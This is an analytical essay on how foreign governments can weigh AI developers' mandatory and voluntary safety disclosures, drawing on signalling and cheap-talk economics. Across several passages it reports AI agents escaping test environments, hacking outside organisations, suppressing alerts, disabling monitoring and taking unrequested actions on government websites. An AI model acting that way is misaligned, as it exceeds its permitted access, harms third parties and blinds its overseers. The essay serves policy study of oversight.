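# Mandatory and Voluntary Safety Disclosures by AI Developers as Evidence for Foreign Governments

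## What do AI companies disclose, and what would a foreign government want to know?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes and policy papers call them frontier developers. Along with their products, they release safety information about what a model can do, how they tested it, what safeguards it has, and what has gone wrong. Some of this is voluntary disclosure. The rest is mandated disclosure, which a law requires the company to publish or file with an authority.

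A developer's closest regulators are in its home state, where it has its headquarters. But people elsewhere use the same models, and failures can affect them too. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI software. A foreign government, meaning here any government outside the home state, has to judge such companies largely from documents the companies wrote for other readers.

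### Four kinds of disclosure

The most general of these documents is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, based on a set of thresholds. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one. Under the terms, reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, each company defines when a risk becomes intolerable, gives specific examples, and commits in the extreme case not to develop or release the model. A framework might set expert-level help with a biological weapon as a threshold and list the safeguards that have to work before release. Because the framework only states the company's intentions, a reader can't learn from it whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

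A model report covers one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. California's statute uses the term "transparency report", and companies often say "system card". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers now routinely publish scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests that researchers use to track how far a model could automate AI research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a marked jump in hacking ability. Other passages tell readers little they could not have guessed, such as OpenAI's statement that its "mini" and "nano" models were smaller and faster variants of its flagship models.

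An incident report notifies an authority of a serious safety or security failure. In California's version, the company gives only the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. Companies also notify authorities less formally. At the end of July 2026, officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's notice concerned Claude models that had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

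Finally, companies disclose information when a regulator demands it through a subpoena or a formal request. OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The number became public because the state included it in a lawsuit on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on anything in the suit.

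Frameworks and model reports are public. Incident reports and answers to regulators are mostly regulator-held filings, which the receiving authority keeps confidential. If the OpenAI case is at all typical, these filings contain the facts a foreign government would most want.

### Choice, duty, and a code in between

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, noted that the announcement included no way to hold them to it. Such disclosure is voluntary, so a company can decline to report or stop reporting.

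AI companies can choose whether to make voluntary safety disclosures, but they may not use them to deceive. California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices in general. The case includes allegedly misleading statements about how safely the company tests its models, and that claim does not depend on whether a statute required the statements.

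When disclosure is a legal duty, developers cannot choose to disclose nothing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, issue a report with each new model, and report critical incidents to the state. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators explained that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient".

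The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Companies may also sign a code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has these duties and must show by other means that it meets them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright another way. A signatory's disclosures under the code are therefore closer to mandated disclosure than the word "voluntary" suggests.

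One document can fall under all of these arrangements. A framework that a company wrote to meet its Seoul commitment may now also satisfy a legal requirement in California and support a claim of compliance in the EU. SB 53 also lets developers put the required content in a longer system card and encourages them to include more than the law requires. Mandatory and voluntary paragraphs then appear together, usually with nothing to show a reader abroad which are which.

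The move from promises to enforceable duties took about three years:

- **21 July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI give their commitments to the White House.
- **21 May 2024.** The British and South Korean governments announce the Seoul commitments. The sixteen signatories include Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer.
- **10 July 2025.** The European Commission publishes the code of practice.
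- **29 September 2025.** Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) records.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin. It sends its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

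Some observers wanted binding regulation from the start. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to such regulation.

### What the foreign reader is trying to find out

A foreign government first wants to know how capable a developer's models are. Model reports help with models on sale, but less with those a company uses only in-house, which may be more capable. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal and public models differ and how much of their computing power goes to internal use. They concede that publishing a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up. Even friendly governments can lack information about capabilities. The Decoder's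 article *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in the spring of 2026 the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to it, while Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly.

A foreign government also wants to know whether the developer can contain what it builds. Even an honest developer cannot disclose an escape it has not noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relays OpenAI's account that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress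 alerts and disable monitoring. Penalties for lying do not address this problem, but a duty to monitor might.

A foreign government would also want to know how many incidents there were, how serious they were, and whose systems the agents entered. The gap between OpenAI's public record and the figure it gave to California shows how far off a count of published cases could be.

Finally, a foreign government would want to know whether the company is deceiving its regulator, or whether the regulator knows the truth and is keeping it from other countries. SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents where US national security requires it. This is an ordinary provision within the United States, but it gives Beijing reason to worry about what is being withheld. Fining a company for false statements addresses only the first concern.

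### Ally, rival and injured state

Suppose that three governments read the same sentence, that OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

An ally will probably treat a company's disclosure as a lead to follow up, because it can talk to the company and ask for more. The European Commission, for example, gets private briefings from the companies, and since August 2026 it can also send providers binding requests for information and fine them for misleading answers. It still does not want to rely on the providers' statements alone and is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting by the German trade publication etailment.

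A rival government has fewer ways to check. In its fact sheet on the 2023 commitments, AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House named twenty governments it had consulted, and China was not among them. The Seoul commitments did include a Chinese company, but they direct details that a company cannot publish to "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That leaves a rival with the public version and whatever its own intelligence services find. It can read the 80 cases as candour, or as the ones somebody chose to admit out of a larger number. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, argues in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that independent confirmation of transparency commitments is worth most where trust is still developing. Trust between rivals may not be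 developing at all. A rival can also use the documents to plan its defences, because a reported jump in hacking ability shows what it may soon have to defend against.

An injured state has narrower questions. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Officials in Canberra would want to know whether their case is among the 80, what the agents took, and who else has seen it. They can test the answer better than most readers because they can compare the company's account with their own server records. A match would make the company's other disclosures somewhat more credible, while a mismatch would do damage that a well-written framework could not repair. The company also has reason to be guarded in what it writes, since the government may later claim compensation.

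These positions can overlap. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European websites among the agents' targets, so the EU is reading these disclosures as an ally, a regulator and an injured party at once.

### The question, and two answers to it

Does a legal duty to disclose make a company's safety information more believable to foreign governments? Lawmakers wrote these duties mostly with domestic readers in mind. SB 53's findings refer to informing "the government and the public". When Newsom signed the bill, he claimed a role for California in shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but setting an example for other lawmakers is different from giving them reliable information.

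Those who answer yes can borrow the domestic argument for disclosure laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with requirements to publish and independent ways to check the claims. If a law penalizes lying and lets a state demand answers, a foreign reader gets some of the benefit without having to enforce the law. The figure of 80 is decent evidence for this view, because OpenAI had not published it and it surfaced after a state with legal powers started asking.

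The opposing view is that a duty to disclose makes disclosure less informative in some ways. When every developer must publish, publishing no longer sets the careful ones apart, and lawyers have good reason to fill the required pages with boilerplate that satisfies the duty but reveals little. The foreign reader must also trust the home state's officials as well as the company. This side can cite the same lawsuit. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that it continues to share information with the attorney general's office. According to NPR, the state built its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures,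 some of them voluntary, and lawyers at every other developer can see that disclosures may be used against the company that makes them.

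## Do penalties for false statements make a company more believable?

Every frontier developer would like foreign governments to believe that it can contain its models, even if it can't. A government that believes this is less likely to restrict the company's products or open an investigation. If companies face no penalty for falsely saying "our agents cannot leave the test environment", a careless company will say it as readily as a careful one, and officials abroad will learn almost nothing from it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The argument for legal penalties is that they deter some careless companies from making the claim, which makes it better evidence of containment when a company does make it.

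### Claims that cost nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper showed that the sender splits the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in.

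Suppose that a score between 0 and 1 measures how well a company contains its models, that all scores are equally likely, and that each company wants the government to think its score is 0.1 higher than it really is. If the government took exact scores at face value, every company would add 0.1. In the usual textbook version of the model, a company can credibly convey only whether its score is above or below 0.3. The government assumes a score of 0.15 if the company says "low" and 0.65 if it says "high", the midpoints of the two intervals. A company at exactly 0.3 has no reason to prefer either message, because the 0.4 it wants the government to assume is halfway between them. If companies want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, they can't credibly convey anything about their scores.

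*The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misreport their own confidence, restates the general result that messages reveal less as the aims of sender and receiver diverge, until they reveal nothing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) explain that full honesty is possible when the two want the same thing, and that messages are worthless when their interests are exactly opposed.

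A company's safety claims are closer to worthless than to informative, because the company wants to look safe whether or not it is. Its interests partly overlap with an allied government's, since neither wants a catastrophe. That may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about hacking incidents before they told the public. But when a government is deciding whether to restrict a product, the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate how safe the product is.

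### When a lie stops paying

For a company that weighs only money, a lie stops paying when

p × q × F + L ≥ G

Here G is what the lie is worth to the company, p is the chance somebody detects it, q is the chance the home state punishes a lie it has detected, and F is the fine. L is everything else the company can expect to lose by lying, such as customers, contracts and private lawsuits.

If a lie is worth $100 million to a company and we assume for now that L is zero, a maximum fine of $1 million leaves the lie profitable at any rate of detection. Even a company that is certain to be caught pays $1 million and keeps $99 million. (All the worked figures in this section are illustrative.)

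California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Even $10 million would not have deterred this lie. Because the cap applies to each violation, a hundred separate violations could bring the total to $100 million, but only if the state detected and punished every one. California's suit against OpenAI relies on an older law, under which the state is asking for $2,500 per violation, as IBTimes UK reported. At that rate, it would take 40,000 violations to reach $100 million.

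The suit also asks the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. That would deter lying somewhat, but a company with an even chance of keeping $100 million or having to return it still gains on average by lying.

A fine that grows with the company can be a stronger deterrent. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. At that maximum, a lie worth $100 million to the company stops being profitable on average once p × q, the chance that it is detected and punished, passes about 17%. To reach that threshold, a regulator that detects half of all lies would have to punish about one in three of those it detects.

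A false statement may well be worth more than $100 million to the company that makes it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A false statement that protected 0.1% of that half would be worth $183 million. If it were worth more than $600 million, even the percentage fine could not deter it by itself.

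In some industries, L is much larger than the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The paper estimated the damage to reputation, meaning lower future sales and more expensive contracts and financing, at more than 7.5 times all the legal and regulatory penalties combined, or roughly $176 million per firm. If a developer expected to lose that much whenever a lie was exposed, a $100 million lie would lose money on average once the chance of exposure passed about 57%, even with no fine.

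That probably overstates how much reputation would restrain an AI company. Investors and lenders had relied on the false accounts and stood to lose money, whereas a developer's customers may not care much that it misled a foreign ministry about its test environment. A regulator had also already caught the 585 firms. Some of the reputational loss therefore depends on enforcement, because an investigation often makes the lie public.

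The expected penalty can also be very small even when the fine on paper is large. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines American food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often treat as a model. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, and it gave up random sampling. While the agency was testing, the chance of detecting a false label (p) was respectable, but the chance that detection led to a penalty (q) seems to have been close to zero.

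Claims about food are also easier to check. Any laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can learn by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data in training it. Containment failures inside a company can be just as hard to see from outside, and OpenAI itself learned of the July escape from the victim.

### What the reader abroad should conclude

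In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are safe, meaning they can contain their models, and 100 are not. A foreign government that can't tell them apart starts with a 50% belief that any given company is safe. Of the 100 safe companies, 95 claim containment. If lying carries almost no penalty and 90 unsafe companies make the same claim, 95 of the 185 claimants are safe, so the claim raises the government's belief only to about 51%. If penalties reduce the number of unsafe claimants to 30, the claim raises that belief to about 76%. If the home state punishes lying only sometimes and 60 unsafe companies still make the claim, belief rises to about 61%.

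Those numbers of liars can be calculated from the deterrence condition. Suppose that unsafe companies' gains from making the claim would be spread evenly between zero and $400 million, and that the fine is $600 million. Each company lies if its gain exceeds the fine it expects to pay. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more suspicious government, perhaps a rival, that starts from a belief of 20%.

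| Chance of detection and punishment (p × q) | Unsafe companies that claim containment | Belief after the claim, starting from 50% | Belief after the claim, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 90% | 51% | 21% |
| 27% | 60% | 61% | 28% |
| 47% | 30% | 76% | 44% |

Even under the strictest enforcement in the table, the suspicious government thinks the company is more likely unsafe than safe. It may also disagree about which row applies, because a rival will often assume that the home state protects its own companies.

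There is some evidence that people find statements more believable when false ones are penalized. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, argued that defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that harm their reputation, has a "warming effect" and makes statements more credible. Arbel (2022), in *The Credibility Effect*, tested the idea on 200 people recruited online. Half read that in an imaginary state false accusers, and only false accusers, would probably have to pay substantial damages. The other half read that false accusers would probably get away with it. Everyone then saw four accusations, one each in a newspaper, on television, on a blog and on social media, and rated how likely each was to be true. Average ratings were about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale under the strict law, a rise of 19%. The effect was largest for television (66 against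 53) and smallest for social media (59 against 52).

These participants had just read about the law, so they were likely to think of it. In a second experiment, Arbel asked another 200 people in the United States and Britain to rate news reports before any mention of law. They believed statements more when they later judged them easier to sue over, but that is only a correlation. Arbel also cites a contrary study, in which shoppers trusted regulated health claims on food about as much as unregulated ones. Government analysts are more likely than shoppers to know what the law is and whether anyone enforces it. They should know about enforcement because a strict law makes false statements more believable as well as true ones. A government that took p × q to be 47% for an American filing, when it was really 7%, would be worse off than one that ignored the filing.

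So far, this section has treated companies as either telling the truth or lying outright, but real documents are more often flattering than false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models a sender that can exaggerate by any amount, with larger exaggerations costing more, for example because of random audits backed by penalties. Almost every sender overstates and the receiver discounts what it hears, so a sender that told the plain truth would look worse than it is. Messages reveal more as the cost of lying rises, but however high that cost is, the best senders still cluster at the top of the scale. If AI companies behave similarly, penalties will help a foreign government tell poor developers from middling ones more than good developers from excellent ones.

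A harsher penalty is not always better, because courts make mistakes and a company that fears a fine for an honest claim may say nothing. Arbel and Mungan (2023), in *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences*, found that when courts sometimes err, moderate regulation of false statements works better than very lax or very strict regulation. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences*, a related analysis, explains that lax rules fail to deter frivolous statements while strict rules deter truthful ones. In the example of the 200 companies, if heavy fines cut the number of unsafe claimants to 30 but also scared off some safe claimants, reducing them from 95 to 60, the belief that a claimant is safe would be 67%. It would be 76% if all 95 safe companies still made the claim.

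### Facts, judgements and honest errors

Penalties apply only to statements that someone can prove false. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and about how the developer manages it. If a company writes that its agents escaped twice in forty tests, a prosecutor could use its records to prove the statement false. If it writes that it considers the remaining risk acceptable, a prosecutor would have to show that it did not think so. Arbel notes that defamation law generally exempts opinions. If the company predicts that its safeguards will hold for next year's model, that prediction can turn out wrong even if the company believed it.

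The threat of a fine should therefore make a foreign government somewhat more willing to believe a company's test results and incident counts, but very little more willing to believe its judgements and forecasts. This limits how much penalties help with containment, because what the government most wants to know about it is largely a forecast.

California's law also exempts a statement made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exemption among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. It probably lowers q, because the state may have to argue about what the company knew, and the company's lawyers can prepare for that by keeping memos that explain why each claim seemed sound. But the exemption also protects careful companies that make mistakes, so safe companies are less likely to stop making disclosures.

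The harder problem is that a company can be wrong without lying. A fine might deter it from calling its test environment isolated when it knows of a way out, but the threat of punishment for lying would not stop it from making the same claim because it had missed the way out.

The OpenAI case depends partly on whether the company lied or was mistaken. The Associated Press described the place the agents escaped from in July as "what was supposed to be an isolated testing environment", which is compatible with an honest error. But the attorney general's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. The court may have to decide what the company knew, but it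 made no difference to Hugging Face whether OpenAI had lied or been mistaken.

Honest error limits what any fine can achieve. If half of the 100 unsafe companies sincerely believe they are safe, those 50 will claim containment as often as the safe companies do, 95% of the time. If penalties hold the other 50 to a rate of 30%, the probability that a company claiming containment is safe is about 60%, compared with 76% in the earlier example. Even if penalties stopped every deliberate lie, that probability would rise only to 67%.

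A law could raise that limit by giving companies a reason to find out whether their claims are true. A law that punished only deliberate lies would give them a reason not to, because a company that never looked for escapes could not knowingly deny one. California's exemption is better designed because it covers only statements that are reasonable as well as sincere, so a company that claimed containment without testing for it could still face a penalty. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and serious monitoring could easily cost more.

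## What does voluntary disclosure signal, and what is lost when it becomes a duty?

A company can make its claims more believable without help from the law by doing something a careless company would find too expensive. Economists call this a costly signal. If a law requires the act, careful and careless companies both do it, and a foreign government can no longer use it to tell them apart.

### Acts that careless companies avoid

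Michael Spence introduced the idea of signaling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see which applicants are productive, but productive people find education easier. A productive worker is worth a wage of 2 and an unproductive one a wage of 1. Each unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive one 1. If employers pay 2 to anybody with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, productive workers will study, because that costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The same raise would cost unproductive workers 1.5, so they won't study. Employers can then pick out the productive workers by their education, even if those workers learned nothing useful from it.

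Suppose an AI developer gains $100 million if people believe it is safe. Letting outside researchers read its test logs costs a safe company $20 million in staff time. It costs an unsafe company $150 million, because the researchers would find escapes that lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Because of this difference in cost, only the safe company opens its logs, and a reader can tell the two apart. A long safety report that cost either company $20 million would not help the reader do so, since both would gain by publishing it.

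James Fearon, a political scientist, described two ways for governments to show resolve in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat and would lose support at home if it backed down. An AI developer sinks costs when it suspends profitable work to review its tests, and ties its hands when it promises in public to stop training under stated conditions. Such a promise is easy to make, so it is only informative if breaking it would harm the developer.

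Costly signals have an advantage over fines abroad because officials in Beijing or Brussels can try to judge for themselves whether an act was expensive for the company, without having to trust an American prosecutor. They might still suspect that the company's home government had privately pushed it to act.

### Why silence does not always look bad

Under some conditions, companies will disclose nearly everything voluntarily. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) model sellers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so sellers disclose any evidence that is better than buyers would otherwise assume, a process economists call unravelling.

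Suppose each AI company has a containment score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. If every company is silent, a foreign government assumes each one scores 0.5, the average. Companies above 0.5 then gain by publishing their scores, and the average among the silent ones falls to 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 now have a reason to publish too, and this continues until only the very worst say nothing. If AI companies behaved like this, a legal duty to publish would add almost no information.

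Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that unravelling stops before every company discloses if publishing harms the company that does it. If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 0.1 from its score, companies below 0.2 stay silent. The government assumes that silent companies score 0.1 on average, so a company at 0.2 would gain 0.1 by proving its score and lose the same amount by publishing. If the harm is 0.25, half of all companies stay silent. AI developers that publish can help hackers and competitors, and can give prosecutors material to use against them. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

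Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), examined a different obstacle, that readers may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. If half of all companies have never measured their containment, a government can't lower its estimate of a silent company very far, because many silent companies have no results to hide. Companies with poor results can therefore stay silent too, and on the same 0-to-1 scale, those scoring below about 0.41 will. If nine in ten companies have results, the cut-off drops to about 0.24.

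This second obstacle matters a great deal in AI because outsiders cannot tell a developer that has never searched its logs for escapes from one that searched and hid what it found.

### When everyone has to publish

In the earlier group of 200 companies, half are safe, and the government starts with a 50% belief that any given company is safe. If safe companies publish a safety framework with probability 0.8 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3, 80 safe and 30 unsafe companies publish. Publication therefore raises the government's belief that a company is safe to 80 out of 110, or about 73%. Of the 90 silent companies, 20 are safe, so silence lowers that belief to about 22%. A rival government that started at 20% would move to 40% after publication or about 7% after silence.

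If a law makes all 200 publish, the act of publishing gives neither government any information, so both return to their starting figures of 50% and 20%. They can learn only from what the disclosures contain.

Whether the contents of mandatory disclosures make up for the lost signal depends on how many unsafe companies make false claims. A government that looks only at which companies publish voluntarily, not at what they write, classifies 80 safe and 70 unsafe companies correctly, 150 in all. Suppose that under the mandate 95 of the safe companies claim they can contain their models, and the government relies on those claims. If penalties hold the number of unsafe companies making the same claim to 30, the government classifies 165 companies correctly. If 60 unsafe companies make it, the government classifies only 135 correctly. The mandate does better as long as fewer than 45 of the 100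 unsafe companies make the claim. This comparison favors the mandate because it leaves out the contents of voluntary documents, which a government could also use.

Supporters of mandates reasonably reply that companies can still exceed the minimum. If the law requires a framework, a careful company can add an outside review. If safe companies do so with probability 0.8 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3, the government's belief that a company is safe again rises to 73% when it adds a review. But the government can draw this inference only if it can tell which steps the law required. The extra step may also cost more than the one it replaced, and some careful companies won't be able to afford it.

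A mandate also gets information from the 90 companies that would have stayed silent. These include 20 safe companies that the government had wrongly distrusted and most of the unsafe ones, whose incidents it probably most wants to hear about. A mandate makes honesty less of a disadvantage too, because when disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports one escape looks worse than a competitor that had three and reported none.

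An opinion post on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich democracies, argues that voluntary reporting adapts more easily than binding rules when technology changes (OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*). That is a fair point about format, but it doesn't help much with a company that would rather not report.

### What companies published when they could choose

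The 2023 White House commitments offer a test of voluntary disclosure, because companies made them publicly and could not be fined for ignoring them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

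The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Even that average is somewhat flattering. Companies scored best on labelling AI-made images and sound, and many of them got those points because they made no such models. The results for individual items are more useful to a foreign government than the totals:

| What the company had to show publicly | Companies that did, out of 16 |
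|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports which uses its model is unsuited to | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Tests for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

All 16 companies reported capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know what they are buying. Disclosure was poorest on the security of model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero in this category, and the average was 17% according to the paper's abstract, which fits the company scores better than the 22.9% in its results section.

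A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero might still guard its weights well. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and describing defences can help a thief, which fits Verrecchia's explanation for silence. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something. A foreign government shouldn't conclude from silence that a company's security is bad, but it shouldn't be much reassured either.

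The study can't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. These six may have been more open anyway, and some of the others barely develop models of their own.

The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, gives companies a more regular way to report. Since February 2025 they have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page records 25 reports in the first round, and the OECD list shows another 35 for 2026 by the end of November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea has also filed twice. Amazon reported only in the first round. Google took part in that round too, according to the OECD (2025), and may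 have submitted an unnamed American entry in the second.

Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing from the list. The Chinese companies are probably ineligible, because only organisations from OECD countries and some associated ones can report, but Meta and xAI could have done so. Under unravelling, their absence would count against them, but only if somebody noticed it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 110 people, recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, and found that about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. If people in the field pay this little attention, a company loses little by not reporting.

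Companies that do report don't risk much, since the OECD does not check the submissions. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 and found most answers general and hard to verify. (Their publisher, Brookings, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.) Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most didn't separate what they already did from what they planned. A careless company could write such a report almost as easily as a careful one, so a foreign government should treat participation as a weak signal.

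### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 contained much more damaging facts. OpenAI had announced nine days earlier that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in a total of six runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

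In the most serious case, a model took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

The disclosure had drawbacks for Anthropic. It came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), and it gave the victims grounds for complaint. But publishing right after OpenAI reduced these drawbacks, because Anthropic could present its own failures as milder. It called them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment, and pointed out that its newest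 model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Anthropic's search may be better evidence of care than its announcement. Anthropic didn't know what it would find, and a company that feared the answer would have had good reason not to look. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told Reuters he suspected that other leading companies had had undetected or undisclosed incidents. As in Dye's model, an outsider can't tell whether a silent company doesn't know of any incidents or is withholding them. But once OpenAI had reported an escape, its competitors would have found it much harder to justify not having checked.

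Anthropic doesn't seem to have published because the law required it. Its post mentioned no legal duty, and incident reports under California's SB 53 go to the state rather than to the public. Fear of exposure is a weak explanation for the search, since O'Neill and Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions. It is a better explanation for going public, because by 30 July Irregular, at least two victims and the European Commission all knew, and any of them could have disclosed what happened. So Anthropic seems to have chosen to look, and after that it had less choice about whether to publish.

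Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, looks less voluntary. That morning the Philadelphia police announced that a Claude model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents later the same day. The company had found the incidents in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the day before publication, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The May application came before the July review, but that review covered only cybersecurity tests, so a foreign official who took "three incidents" as a full count in July would have been wrong.

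The White House responded that notification was "not optional" for any AI company, but it didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to notify. A foreign government could lose more than it gains from this. Companies that disclose will get less credit for it, because they can no longer claim that they did so voluntarily. And without a known penalty, there is little reason to think that other companies will start disclosing.

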